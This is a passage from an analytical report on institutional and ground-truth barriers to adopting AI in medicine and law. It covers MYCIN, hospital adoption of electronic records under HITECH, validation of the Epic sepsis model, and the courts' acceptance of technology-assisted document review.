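Lawyers who knew where a tool fails could escape the paradox by checking only those parts of its output. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 allows less checking if earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that a lawyer who can't run such a test has to check everything or accept a significant risk. The test is expensive. To be 95% sure that a tool makes a certain kind of error in fewer than 1% of documents, a firm would have to check about 300 documents and find no such error, and it might have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model. Guha and colleagues call for public benchmarks in law,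 which could let many firms share the cost.

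## The record of electronic health records

Electronic health records (EHRs), the software hospitals and clinics use to keep patients' files, are a useful test of what institutional friction can do alone. They only store and display what people enter, so a shortage of right answers can't have made them perform badly. Developers pioneered them in the 1970s, but most US hospitals didn't adopt them until the 2010s. The lack of electronic records also helped keep one of the first strong medical AI programs out of use.

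### MYCIN

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. It applied hand-written rules drawn from specialists' experience. For meningitis, it had to recommend drugs before the laboratory had identified the organism.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the computer program MYCIN on ten difficult meningitis cases. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that one of the prescribers was a computer.

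| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases (of 10) in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 55.5% | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 |

MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was only two ratings out of 80, so it is fair to conclude that it was about as good as the specialists. The raters often disagreed with each other, which may help explain why MYCIN scored only 65% even though it never missed an organism. In one case, four raters would have given penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, but the other four wanted a second drug as well and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Yu and colleagues limited the evaluation to ten cases because of the time each rater needed to study them and judge 100 prescriptions.

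Doctors never used MYCIN routinely, and *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains why. Its developers thought most doctors were satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics. A doctor who did want advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of questions, many of which asked for laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. The team considered linking the computers but lacked the resources, and it doubted that a research machine could serve doctors reliably. Two of the specialists were also leaving Stanford, and the researchers had become more interested in other problems. They stopped active work in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made much of MYCIN's knowledge obsolete.

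Liability may have contributed. *Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health*, a much later account, cites both legal concerns and the half hour of data entry as reasons. Yu and colleagues listed legal implications among the open questions, but the developers don't mention the law when they explain why they stopped.

Unlike MYCIN, the same group's next program, ONCOCIN, did reach the clinic. Doctors in Stanford's cancer clinic began using it in May 1981 for advice on chemotherapy. It replaced a paper form they already had to fill in, and a session took five to seven minutes. Since the hospital and the malpractice law were the same, this suggests that MYCIN's main problem was how badly it fitted into a doctor's day. The comparison isn't clean, though, because ONCOCIN followed written treatment protocols. Doctors could check much of its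 advice against them, which they couldn't do with MYCIN's.

### How hospitals went digital

Thirty years later, most hospitals still couldn't have supplied MYCIN with a complete patient record. Harvard Gazette's *U.S. hospitals slow to adopt electronic health records, citing cost* (2009) reports a national survey by Ashish Jha and colleagues, which found that fewer than 2% of US hospitals had a comprehensive system and fewer than 8% had a basic one. Yet 75% already had electronic laboratory and radiology systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Very few hospitals boast comprehensive EHR systems*, so hospitals had often computerised individual departments without a shared record to join them.

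In February 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records. American Hospital Association (2017) puts the programme's size at $27 billion. To collect the money, a hospital had to show "meaningful use" of a certified system by meeting targets such as entering drug orders by computer for a minimum share of patients.

The middle column below comes from *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026) by ONC, the federal office that oversees health information technology. That column counts hospitals with at least a basic system, in which staff can document patient information, place orders and see test results. The right-hand column is a rough estimate of adoption without the payments.

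| Year | Hospitals with a basic EHR | Estimate at the 2008–09 pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9% | 9% |
| 2010 | 16% | 16% |
| 2012 | 44% | 28% |
| 2014 | 76% | 44% |
| 2016 | 88% | 61% |
| 2018 | 98% | 76% |

The estimate assumes that adoption follows an S-shaped curve, as it does for many technologies, so the odds of adoption (the number of hospitals with a system divided by the number without one) grow by the same factor each year. Adoption rose from 8.7% in 2008 to 11.9% in 2009, according to Harvard Gazette's *U.S. hospitals making only modest gains in adoption of electronic health records*. The odds therefore rose from 0.095 to 0.135, and at that pace they double every two years.

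On this estimate, hospitals would have reached 76% in 2018 instead of 2014, so the payments brought adoption forward by about four years. The estimate is fragile because it extrapolates from only two surveys. Hospitals may also have already been responding to the new law in 2009, in which case the payments had a larger effect than the table suggests. *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2014) estimated a smaller effect of about two years, but it used a looser definition of adoption and covered only independent hospitals.

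### What payments and privacy laws changed

A better way to estimate the effect is to compare hospitals that could get the money with hospitals that couldn't. Rehabilitation, long-term care and psychiatric hospitals were ineligible, as American Hospital Association (2016) explains. Julia Adler-Milstein and Jha compared 851 ineligible hospitals with 4,268 eligible ones between 2008 and 2015. In University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017), adoption among eligible hospitals rises by 3.2 points a year before the payments and 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, the annual rise went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The effect of the payments is the difference between the two changes:

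(14.2 − 3.2) − (3.3 − 0.1) = 7.8 points a year

That is a little over half of the 14.2 points. The rest presumably came from cheaper and better software, and from hospitals that would have bought a system anyway. Adler-Milstein and Jha acknowledge that there may have been many such hospitals.

The figure is probably somewhat too high. Psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals order fewer tests and keep patients longer, so they may have had less use for the software. They also started with almost no adoption, a stage when growth is usually slow, while eligible hospitals had reached the stage when adoption speeds up without help. Even so, money clearly had a large effect.

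By 2002, about half the states had laws that restricted hospitals from disclosing patients' records without permission. Miller and Tucker (2008), in *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, studied when 2,910 hospitals adopted electronic records and estimated that the laws reduced adoption by 24%.

States with privacy laws were larger and richer, so a simple comparison between states would have been misleading. Miller and Tucker instead used only the variation in the laws that they could predict from how much people in each state valued privacy. They measured this by sign-ups to the "Do Not Call" list, which blocks telephone salespeople, and by opposition to national identity cards. The method fails if people who value privacy also discouraged their hospitals from buying computers by means other than the laws, which is possible.

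Their evidence on how the privacy laws worked is more convincing. An electronic record is more useful when other hospitals can read it. In states without a privacy law, one hospital's adoption made a neighbouring hospital about 7% more likely to adopt. In states with a law, it made almost no difference, and hospitals were less likely to choose software compatible with their neighbours'. The laws also had no clear effect on software that hospitals gain nothing from sharing, so a general dislike of computers in those states probably doesn't explain the difference.

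Some states relaxed their privacy rules. Silva (2009) reports that adoption rose by 21% in those states around the time of the change and by 11% in the others. Privacy advocates replied that cost was the real obstacle. Both the rules and cost could have slowed adoption, since a system that can't exchange records is worth less for the same price. By 2018 nearly every hospital had a system, whatever its state's law, so the privacy rules only delayed adoption.

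### What the records achieved

Miller and Tucker cite an estimate that widespread adoption of electronic health records could cut annual US health spending of $1.9 trillion by $81 billion, or about 4%.

The measured savings from electronic health records have been disappointing. The economist Leila Agha followed Medicare patients' hospital stays from 1998 to 2005 and found that billed charges rose by about 1.3% after hospitals adopted the technology, with little effect on deaths, readmissions or harm from drugs. Later work by Sunny Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein found that hospitals with more electronic functions had slightly higher death rates at first, but the rates fell as the systems matured. Staff may have needed years to learn to use the systems well, though hospitals that bought more software may also have been improving in other ways.

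Electronic health records took up much of doctors' time. In 2016 the physician Christine Sinsky and colleagues reported that the 57 US doctors they observed spent nearly two hours on the record and other desk work for every hour with patients. Doctors had paperwork before they had computers, so the software doesn't account for all of that time. But the workload helps to explain why drafting notes and care plans is now one of doctors' most common uses of AI.

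Researchers also had trouble deciding how to measure the benefits. *Electronic Health Record Adoption and Quality Improvement in US Hospitals* compared changes in quality across hospitals between 2004 and 2007 and concluded that the existing quality measures might be unsuitable for judging the effects of electronic records. In the University of Michigan release, Adler-Milstein said it was "a bit hard to say" whether HITECH was good value and predicted that it would seem worthwhile in another ten years.

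### Why digital records did not supply ground truth

When hospitals put their records on computers, developers gained millions of cases for training models. This eased the shortage of data more than the shortage of right answers, because much of the record consists of what doctors suspected, ordered and billed for. It often doesn't show what was wrong with the patient or how the patient fared after going home.

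The best-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic, whose record software covers about half of US patients, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals turned it on. The model combined about 50 variables from the record, including medication orders, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*.

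Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who tested the model, describes two problems with its training in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis patients by their billing codes, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It also took sepsis to begin when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Together with the choice of variables, this lets the model look good in the following way:

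1. A doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics.
2. The orders appear in the record.
3. The model reads them and raises the patient's risk score.
4. The patient later receives a bill for sepsis, and the model gets credit for a correct prediction.

The usual accuracy measure for such models is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. An AUC of 50% is no better than a coin toss. Epic had reported 76% to 83%. Singh and colleagues used a definition of the condition closer to the government's, excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened, and found an AUC of 63%.

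*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. The model caught 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not treated promptly, or 7% of the sepsis cases. These were the patients an early warning could most plausibly have helped.

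A later study of 77,000 adults directly tested whether the model's predictions followed doctors' actions. The table gives the results from the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

| Predictions counted | Accuracy (AUC) |
|---|---|
| All, throughout the hospital stay | 87% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Only those before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 53% |

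According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic responded that hospitals using the model had reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. This may well be true of some hospitals, since an alert that only repeats a doctor's suspicion could still prompt busy staff to act on it. But Epic chose which hospitals to cite, and those hospitals had also organised their staff around the alerts.

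Better labels and inputs helped Epic's sepsis model. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals could tune on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUC was 82% to 92%, against 65% to 84% for the original. When they counted only predictions made before a clinician showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 80% to 90%. The new version also raises many false alarms. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours.

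Even this improved test relies on clinicians' decisions. Wong and colleagues could count a patient as having sepsis only if somebody had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. As with the expert panels described earlier, a model that copied the doctors' mistakes would get a perfect score, even though it missed the patients who most needed a warning. A larger set of records wouldn't fix this. Doctors would have to review a sample of charts by hand, or researchers would have to test every patient in a study, including those nobody suspected of having sepsis.

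### Sharing and pooling records

Hospitals were much slower to share electronic records than to install the software for them. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibited hospitals and software companies from unreasonably blocking the exchange of health information, and the main rules took effect in 2021. That year, 62% of hospitals had electronic access to outside records when treating a patient, according to Healthcare Dive, although nearly all had an electronic system. Healthcare Finance News reports that 74% of hospitals could export records in bulk, most often for analysis and reporting. By comparison, Miller and Tucker report that 38% of hospitals shared any data electronically in 2005.

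The Cures Act mainly helps records follow the patient. A company that wants to train on them still has to remove identifying details or get permission. Firms that already run the record software are best placed to do this. Epic's Cosmos database pools records, with identifying details removed, from hospitals that agree to contribute. In 2025 researchers at Epic and Microsoft used it to train CoMET, a family of models, on the histories of 118 million patients. CoMET treats a history as a sequence of events, such as diagnoses, test results and prescriptions, and learns to predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. On 78 tasks, including predicting diagnoses and the course of a disease, it generally matched or beat models built specifically for each task.

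CoMET shows that institutions can get around the data barrier when they already trust one company with the records. NHS England gave researchers access to de-identified records of about 57 million people to train a similar model, Foresight, but paused the work in 2025 after family doctors' representatives objected that nobody had consulted them about this use of data collected for Covid research.

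Pooling records from many hospitals reduces errors specific to one hospital, but not errors common to all of them. If one hospital's coders often confuse two kinds of pneumonia, records from 300 other health systems will mostly outweigh the mistake. If doctors everywhere overlook the same early signs of a disease, the pooled records will all have the same gap, and a model trained to predict the next entry will learn to predict the late diagnosis. Pooled records are therefore most useful for outcomes that hospitals record reliably, such as deaths and readmissions, and least useful for judging whether the doctor made the right choice.

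### How far the comparison with AI goes

The history of electronic records supports the institutional explanation in one important respect. Cost, disrupted routines and privacy rules held back a useful technology for decades, and missing ground truth in the product itself did not contribute to the delay. But licensing and malpractice law, which defenders of that explanation stress most, seem to have mattered little, because a doctor who types a note instead of writing it by hand still makes the decision and signs for it. The history is therefore good evidence about adoption but almost none about autonomous use.

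Buying a record system also differs from trusting a machine's judgement. A nurse may notice a blank space where the software has lost a test result, but a plausible wrong diagnosis from a model looks the same on the screen as a correct one. A hospital can decide once to adopt electronic records, whereas a doctor has to decide whether to believe a model each time it gives advice.

AI has spread faster among doctors than the comparison with electronic health records would suggest. According to the American Medical Association, physicians' use of AI nearly doubled in three years, without federal payments on the scale of HITECH. A doctor can try a chatbot with little effort, while a hospital has to retrain its whole staff to change its records. AI developers also benefit from the electronic records HITECH paid for. MYCIN's users had to retype laboratory results, but a model inside the record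 software can read them directly. By 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their EHR, according to TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR integrated predictive AI spikes*.

Institutional barriers were not the only reason hospitals were slow to adopt electronic records. Hospitals named cost as the main obstacle, but whether a cost is too high depends on the expected return, and nobody could show them what the return would be. If a hospital could have seen in advance that a system would pay for itself, borrowing the money would have been much easier. The HITECH Act did not settle the question of returns, because the government paid hospitals for using the software, which officials could check, rather than for improving patients' health, which they mostly couldn't measure.

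A similar subsidy could probably bring medical AI into wide use within a few years, but it wouldn't show hospitals which tools work. Many hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model because it came with software they already had, and few tested it first. In August 2025, four years after Singh and colleagues published their results, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the model.

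## The record of legal technology

The legal profession tested technology-assisted review (TAR) much more carefully than hospitals tested Epic's sepsis model. TAR, also called predictive coding, is software that learns from lawyers' labels which documents matter in a lawsuit. Lawyers could easily measure its mistakes, researchers compared it with human reviewers, and judges approved its use. Yet in a 2022 American Bar Association survey, ten years after the first approval, 73% of lawyers said they were completely unfamiliar with predictive coding.

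### How the software learns and how lawyers check it

During the discovery stage of a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. In a large case, the demands can cover millions of emails, and somebody has to decide which ones to hand over. This review can account for 50% to 90% of discovery costs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Under Fire*.

The first US judge to approve TAR in a published opinion was Peck (2012), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a sex discrimination suit involving about three million emails. The plan in that case worked like this:

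1. The defendant's senior lawyers read a random sample of 2,399 emails and mark each one as relevant or not.
2. They also mark emails found with keyword searches, including about 4,000 from keywords that the plaintiffs suggested.
3. The software learns what distinguishes the relevant emails and gives every email a score from 0 to 100.
4. In each of seven rounds, the lawyers read at least 500 more emails to see whether the software is finding new relevant ones.
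5. The lawyers review the high-scoring emails and hand over the relevant ones.
6. They read another random sample of 2,399 emails, this time from those the software rejected.

The labels from the first four steps train the software. The last step checks the results when the software is in use, so that the lawyers can estimate recall, the share of relevant documents that the review found. The other standard measure is precision, the share of the documents the review picked out that are relevant.

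Suppose a company has a million emails. The software picks out 50,000, of which 40,000 are relevant, so its precision is 80%. The lawyers then read 2,400 of the 950,000 rejected emails and find 24 relevant ones, or 1%. If 1% of all the rejected emails are relevant, the software missed about 9,500.

recall = found ÷ (found + missed) = 40,000 ÷ (40,000 + 9,500) = 81%

A different random sample might have contained a few more or fewer relevant emails. At the 95% confidence level, the software missed between about 6,100 and 14,100 relevant emails, so recall is between 74% and 87%.

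This check takes little time because the sample hardly needs to grow with the collection. For a margin of error of two percentage points, lawyers need to review 2,345 documents from a collection of 100,000 and 2,401 from one of 30 million. At 22 seconds a document, the larger sample takes about 15 hours. By contrast, a brief with twice as many citations takes twice as long to check.

The check has two weaknesses. If relevant documents are very rare, the sample may contain only one or two, and the estimate becomes almost useless. The result also depends on who marks the sample, usually lawyers for the side that would prefer to hand over less. If the lawyers in the example took a narrower view of relevance and found only 12 relevant emails among the rejects, the estimated recall would rise to 89% without the software finding anything more.

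### Tests of keyword search and human reviewers

Before TAR, lawyers mostly searched by keyword and read the results. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) tested keyword search on just under 40,000 documents that a company's lawyers needed to defend a large lawsuit. Two of the lawyers wrote 51 requests, and experienced paralegals ran the searches on an IBM system. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, and each search continued until the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75%.

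Blair and Maron then sampled documents the searches had missed and gave them to the lawyers to judge, without saying where they came from. Recall averaged 20% across the 40 scored requests and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. These figures are upper limits, because Blair and Maron sampled only the parts of the collection where they expected to find relevant documents.

The lawyers had no easy way to notice the problem. On average, 79% of the documents they received were relevant, so the results looked good, and they never saw the relevant documents that the search had missed. A keyword search works only if the searcher can guess the words used in useful documents, which is hard to do.

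Grossman and Cormack (2011) compared TAR with manual review in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*. Their data came from a 2009 exercise at the Text Retrieval Conference, which a US government standards agency runs. Teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company, for documents that answered mock legal requests. Law students or professional reviewers separately read about 7,000 documents per request. When a team disputed a reviewer's decision, a senior lawyer's ruling counted as correct.

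The table compares the two teams that Grossman and Cormack chose with the human reviewers.

| Request | TAR recall | Human recall | TAR precision | Human precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| 202 | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| 203 | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| 204 | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| 207 | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

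TAR's precision was much higher for four of the five requests. Its lead in recall came almost entirely from two requests, and the average difference was not statistically significant. But TAR took far less work, since people read only 1.9% of the documents on average. The University of Waterloo team spent about 30 hours on each request, while reading the whole collection at 22 seconds a document would have taken about 5,100 hours.

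The human reviewers often made simple mistakes. One professional reviewer rejected an email whose writer planned to be "shredding" until 11am, although the request asked for documents about destroying records. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that reviewers had missed on two requests. They judged that 65% of the misses were plain errors, 31% came from misreading the instructions, and only 4% were open to argument.

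Grossman and Cormack picked two of the 11 teams for their study because they thought those two were the most likely to beat human review, and Cormack had worked on one of them. The results show that very good TAR can beat ordinary human review, but they are weak evidence of how typical TAR performs.

The exercise also shows how law can create something close to ground truth. In earlier research by Ellen Voorhees, which Grossman and Cormack cite, pairs of assessors agreed on fewer than half of the documents that either had marked as relevant. Voorhees concluded that no system could do much better than 65% recall with 65% precision, because people agreed with each other only that well. Both TAR teams exceeded these figures, probably in part because one senior lawyer explained what counted as relevant and made the final decisions. Relying on one lawyer's judgment works for sorting documents,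 because few people would argue about whether an email concerns shredding, but it wouldn't work for settlement advice.

### How the courts accepted it

In a 2011 article, Peck wrote that many lawyers seemed to be waiting for a judge to approve TAR before using it. Approving it in *Da Silva Moore* was fairly easy because the parties had agreed to use it and disagreed only about how. Peck cited research by Blair and Maron and by Grossman and Cormack, and called the belief that human review is the "gold standard" a myth.

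The plaintiffs objected that nobody could be sure the method was reliable, and they wanted the court to apply the rules that keep unreliable expert testimony out of trials. Peck replied that those rules apply to evidence at trial, not to how lawyers search for documents, and that the plaintiffs could raise reliability again once there were results to examine. Butler Snow's *2012* (2012) reports that the district judge upheld the rulings that April. In 2015, Peck wrote in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* that it was "black letter law" that courts would let a party use TAR on its own documents.

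Judges still disagree about how much a party must disclose about the checks on its document review. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 order requiring Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked as not relevant. Days earlier, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a judge in the same federal district had refused to make LinkedIn disclose its error estimates because the plaintiffs had not shown a specific fault in what it handed over. Exterro's *When AI and Hyperlinks Meet Discovery* describes a third order from that district, also in July, that requires validation figures for AI review.

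According to *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, by the former judge Peck (2026), *Schulte* is also the first federal ruling to accept generative AI for the final decision on which documents to hand over. LinkedIn's lawyers checked samples of the AI's decisions. The plaintiffs did not challenge this use of AI, and the judge did not question it. For most documents, no lawyer reads the file before the AI's decision takes effect, which is very close to autonomous use. Checking the AI statistically takes little work, which probably helps explain why nobody objected, although lawyers had also been using less advanced software in discovery for 14 years by then.

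Generative AI may not be much better than older TAR at this task. In a case study for the law firm Redgrave, Relativity's generative tool reached 87.7% recall, against 64.4% for a conventional process using the company's older software. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) finds that the difference essentially disappears in a fair comparison. In the case study, human reviewers made the final decision on documents the older software found, but not on those the generative tool found. If the older software found 85% of the relevant documents and the reviewers wrongly rejected a quarter of those, recall would fall to 64%, and the reviewers would account for most of the missed documents.

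### Why most lawyers still search by keyword

In the American Bar Association's 2022 survey, 80.6% of respondents used search terms to go through electronic documents and 19.2% used predictive coding. Specialists use predictive coding more. eDiscovery Today's *The 2026 State of the Industry Report is Out!* (2026) reports a survey of 559 people, more than a third of them at companies that sell discovery software or services. About 34% of respondents use predictive coding in all or most of their cases, and 27% use it in very few or none.

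Proof of accuracy seems to have had little direct effect on lawyers. Blair and Maron showed how badly keyword search can fail, but it was still the usual method 37 years later. The research mattered more to judges, who relied on it when they approved technology-assisted review (TAR).

Court approval mattered to some lawyers, and a lack of it may now be slowing the adoption of generative AI. *A Reflection on eDiscovery Today's 2026 State of the Industry Report* (Fong, 2026) lists the lack of case law among the main obstacles that discovery specialists name. But approval can't have been the main obstacle for lawyers who were still unfamiliar with predictive coding ten years after the court approved it in *Da Silva Moore*.

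Hourly billing gives law firms a reason not to learn about technology-assisted review (TAR). The defendant in *Da Silva Moore* estimated that reviewing documents would cost about $5 each. At that price, a firm would bring in $5 million by reading a million documents and $95,000 by reading 1.9% of them. A client who knew this would insist on TAR, but many clients don't follow discovery methods closely. Bloomberg Government's *Most In-House Litigation Teams Using Advanced AI, Despite Risks* reports that some companies don't want their outside lawyers to use AI at all, while others want it to cut their bills.

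Two more ordinary reasons probably matter at least as much as billing. One is that TAR takes a lot of work to set up, even in a small case. Under the *Da Silva Moore* plan, lawyers had to read more than 12,000 documents to train and check the software, so in a case with 10,000 emails, reading them all would have been quicker. About two thirds of the lawyers in the American Bar Association's survey work alone or in firms with fewer than 50 lawyers, and many of them rarely see a case large enough for TAR. Keyword search may be the sensible choice for them, although it misses many relevant documents.

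The other reason is that TAR involves the opponent. The defendant in *Da Silva Moore* agreed to show the plaintiffs every unprivileged email it used for training, including the irrelevant ones. Few companies would be happy to do this. Peck's 2011 article advised lawyers to consider dropping TAR, or to ask the court first, if their opponents wouldn't agree to it. ACEDS's *2025 Legal AI Report* says lawyers still need to learn how to negotiate agreements that involve TAR. The check that made TAR acceptable to judges also gave opponents something to argue about, while lawyers who used keywords often had less to explain.

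The research persuaded judges, and their rulings made TAR safe to use in large cases. Small cases, negotiation and billing probably kept it from spreading much further. The surveys don't cover the years around 2012, so they can't show whether use jumped after the first ruling.

### Legal research, LegalZoom and generative AI

Online legal research spread much more widely. Lexis began selling searchable case law to lawyers in 1973, and Westlaw followed in 1975. According to 2022 American Bar Association figures reported by Legal News, 56% of lawyers regularly used free online services for legal research and another 29% used them occasionally. Online research caused no serious conflict over licensing because the customers were lawyers, who decided for themselves what the cases meant.

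Lawyers also adopted computerized case search without any proof of its recall. A search can miss relevant cases, as the searches in Blair and Maron's study missed relevant documents, and lawyers rarely sample what their searches leave out. However, the opposing lawyer can search the same cases and has every reason to find what the first lawyer missed. Nobody had to design this check, but it works only in disputes with a competent opponent. In discovery, only one side can search the files, so the other side needs a statistical estimate of what was missed.

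LegalZoom sells to the public instead of to lawyers. It prepares routine documents, such as trademark applications, from customers' answers to a questionnaire. Curl and colleagues list four disputes over the unauthorised practice of law:

- In 2011, customers in Missouri sued. LegalZoom failed to get the case dismissed, then paid compensation and changed how it did business.
- In 2015, the North Carolina State Bar obtained a court judgment, with LegalZoom's consent, that set conditions on its service.
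- In 2017, trademark lawyers in California sued over its trademark service.
- In 2024, a New Jersey customer brought a class action.

LegalZoom survived the lawsuits and went public in 2021. The suits cost it money and changed its services, and they may have discouraged other companies from offering similar services, though there is no way to count how many. The work is fairly easy to check, at least for form, because a government office examines every trademark application, but the dispute was about who was doing the work and for whom.

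Large law firms have adopted generative AI much faster than lawyers adopted TAR. Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) reports that 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers gave Bloomberg Law details of their technology, and all of them said they used AI tools built for legal work in 2025. Firms chose which questions to answer, and a firm counts as a user even if only a few of its lawyers use the tools. Bloomberg Law's *State of Practice Survey Results*, based on more than 750 legal professionals, finds that nearly 70% of attorneys use generative AI for legal research. Smaller firms were well behind in the American Bar Association's 2024 survey, in which 46% of lawyers at firms of 100 or more used AI, compared with 18% of lawyers working alone, according to the ABA Journal.

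These firms also bill by the hour, so hourly billing can't be a complete barrier to tools that save time. Generative AI is easier to adopt than TAR because a lawyer can try it on one memo without any setup or the other side's agreement. Firms use it even though its errors are harder to measure than TAR's, since no random sample can show how many good arguments a memo left out. Use is much lower in discovery, where opponents and judges may ask how a party chose its documents. In eDiscovery Today's survey, 17.7% of respondents use generative AI in all or most of their cases.

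The barriers to using AI named most often in ACEDS's report are privacy and confidentiality (56%) and cost (47%), ahead of the risk that AI makes things up (31%). These answers fit the institutional explanation better than the ground-truth one, although a survey can't show which barriers change what lawyers do.

### Why discovery did not clearly get cheaper

Curl and colleagues find no clear evidence that discovery became cheaper, even though computers made documents much easier to search. Discovery still accounts for a third to half of litigation costs in cases that use it. Among the 200 largest US companies, average litigation costs in cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees rose 74%, from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, while consumer prices rose about 25%. These figures can't isolate the effect of computers, since the companies may have faced more lawsuits.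 They also predate the courts' acceptance of technology-assisted review (TAR).

Costs stayed high partly because companies now store far more documents than they kept on paper. Each side can also use discovery to hurt the other, either by requesting far too many documents, which forces the opponent to pay for the review, or by handing over so many that the useful ones are hard to find. An association of civil defence lawyers estimated that parties hand over more than 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial. Defence lawyers tend to want less discovery, so the estimate may be high.

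Based on the shares above, document review makes up between 17% and 45% of the cost of a lawsuit with discovery. If AI made review free and nothing else changed, the lawsuit would cost that much less. But the other side would probably ask for more documents, much as cheaper motions could lead both sides to file more of them.

Judges could limit this growth, because federal rules require discovery to be proportionate to the case. But Curl and colleagues point out that proportionality depends partly on cost, so cheaper review can justify larger requests. The judge in *Schulte* let LinkedIn use 25 keyword searches to narrow its documents before the AI reviewed them, partly because processing several terabytes of data would have been expensive. That argument will weaken if the AI becomes much cheaper.

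Even when the bill stays the same, the technology may help parties find evidence that they would otherwise have missed, and some cases may end more fairly as a result. The history of discovery is also weak evidence about the cost of wills and other work with no opposing party.

### Who controls legal data

US judges' opinions are not under copyright, but collecting them all and keeping them organised is expensive. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and LexisNexis have done this for decades. Westlaw's editors also write headnotes, which are short summaries of each legal point in a case, and sort them by topic.

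*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* concerned the headnotes. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to train a search engine to answer legal questions with passages from judgments. Thomson Reuters refused to license Westlaw to a competitor, so Ross bought about 25,000 memos of questions and answers that another company had written using Westlaw's headnotes. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed in early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and rejected its fair use defence. Ross appealed.

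Ross could have found the opinions elsewhere, but it lacked examples that matched a legal question with the right passage. The headnotes were useful because experts had already done much of that matching. In this case the shortage of ground truth and the barrier to data were the same problem, because the right answers existed but a competitor owned them.

Open collections have made court opinions much easier to get. Harvard Law School's library scanned about 40 million pages of court decisions for its Caselaw Access Project. A start-up that LexisNexis later bought paid for the scanning in return for limits on commercial use, which ended in 2024. The nonprofit Free Law Project also publishes opinions and court filings. These collections lack Westlaw's headnotes.

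Law firms' client files are probably harder to pool than patient records. Hospitals can contribute records to a shared database such as Epic's Cosmos without giving one patient an advantage over another. Law firms' clients sue each other and negotiate against each other, so a model trained on one company's settlement files could help its next opponent. Removing names wouldn't solve this, because the valuable information is how much the company was willing to pay.

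Researchers who need real legal documents therefore depend on unusual events. The 2009 TAR tests used Enron's emails because a federal regulator had obtained them during an investigation. The 2008 tests used about seven million documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Grossman and Cormack acknowledge that participants may already have known the Enron story, which could have affected the results.

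TAR largely avoids this problem because it learns from labels on the documents in one case and doesn't need other clients' files. LinkedIn used Relativity's generative tool with no training set, only written instructions and samples to check the results. Closed files are therefore a much smaller obstacle to sorting documents than to giving advice, where a model would have to learn from what happened to many earlier clients.

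## Cases in which the task or the rules differ, but not both

In a few real cases, one cause is present and the other is mostly absent. These cases come close to the comparisons needed to separate the two causes, but none is a clean experiment.

### Radiology: often easy to check, but restricted

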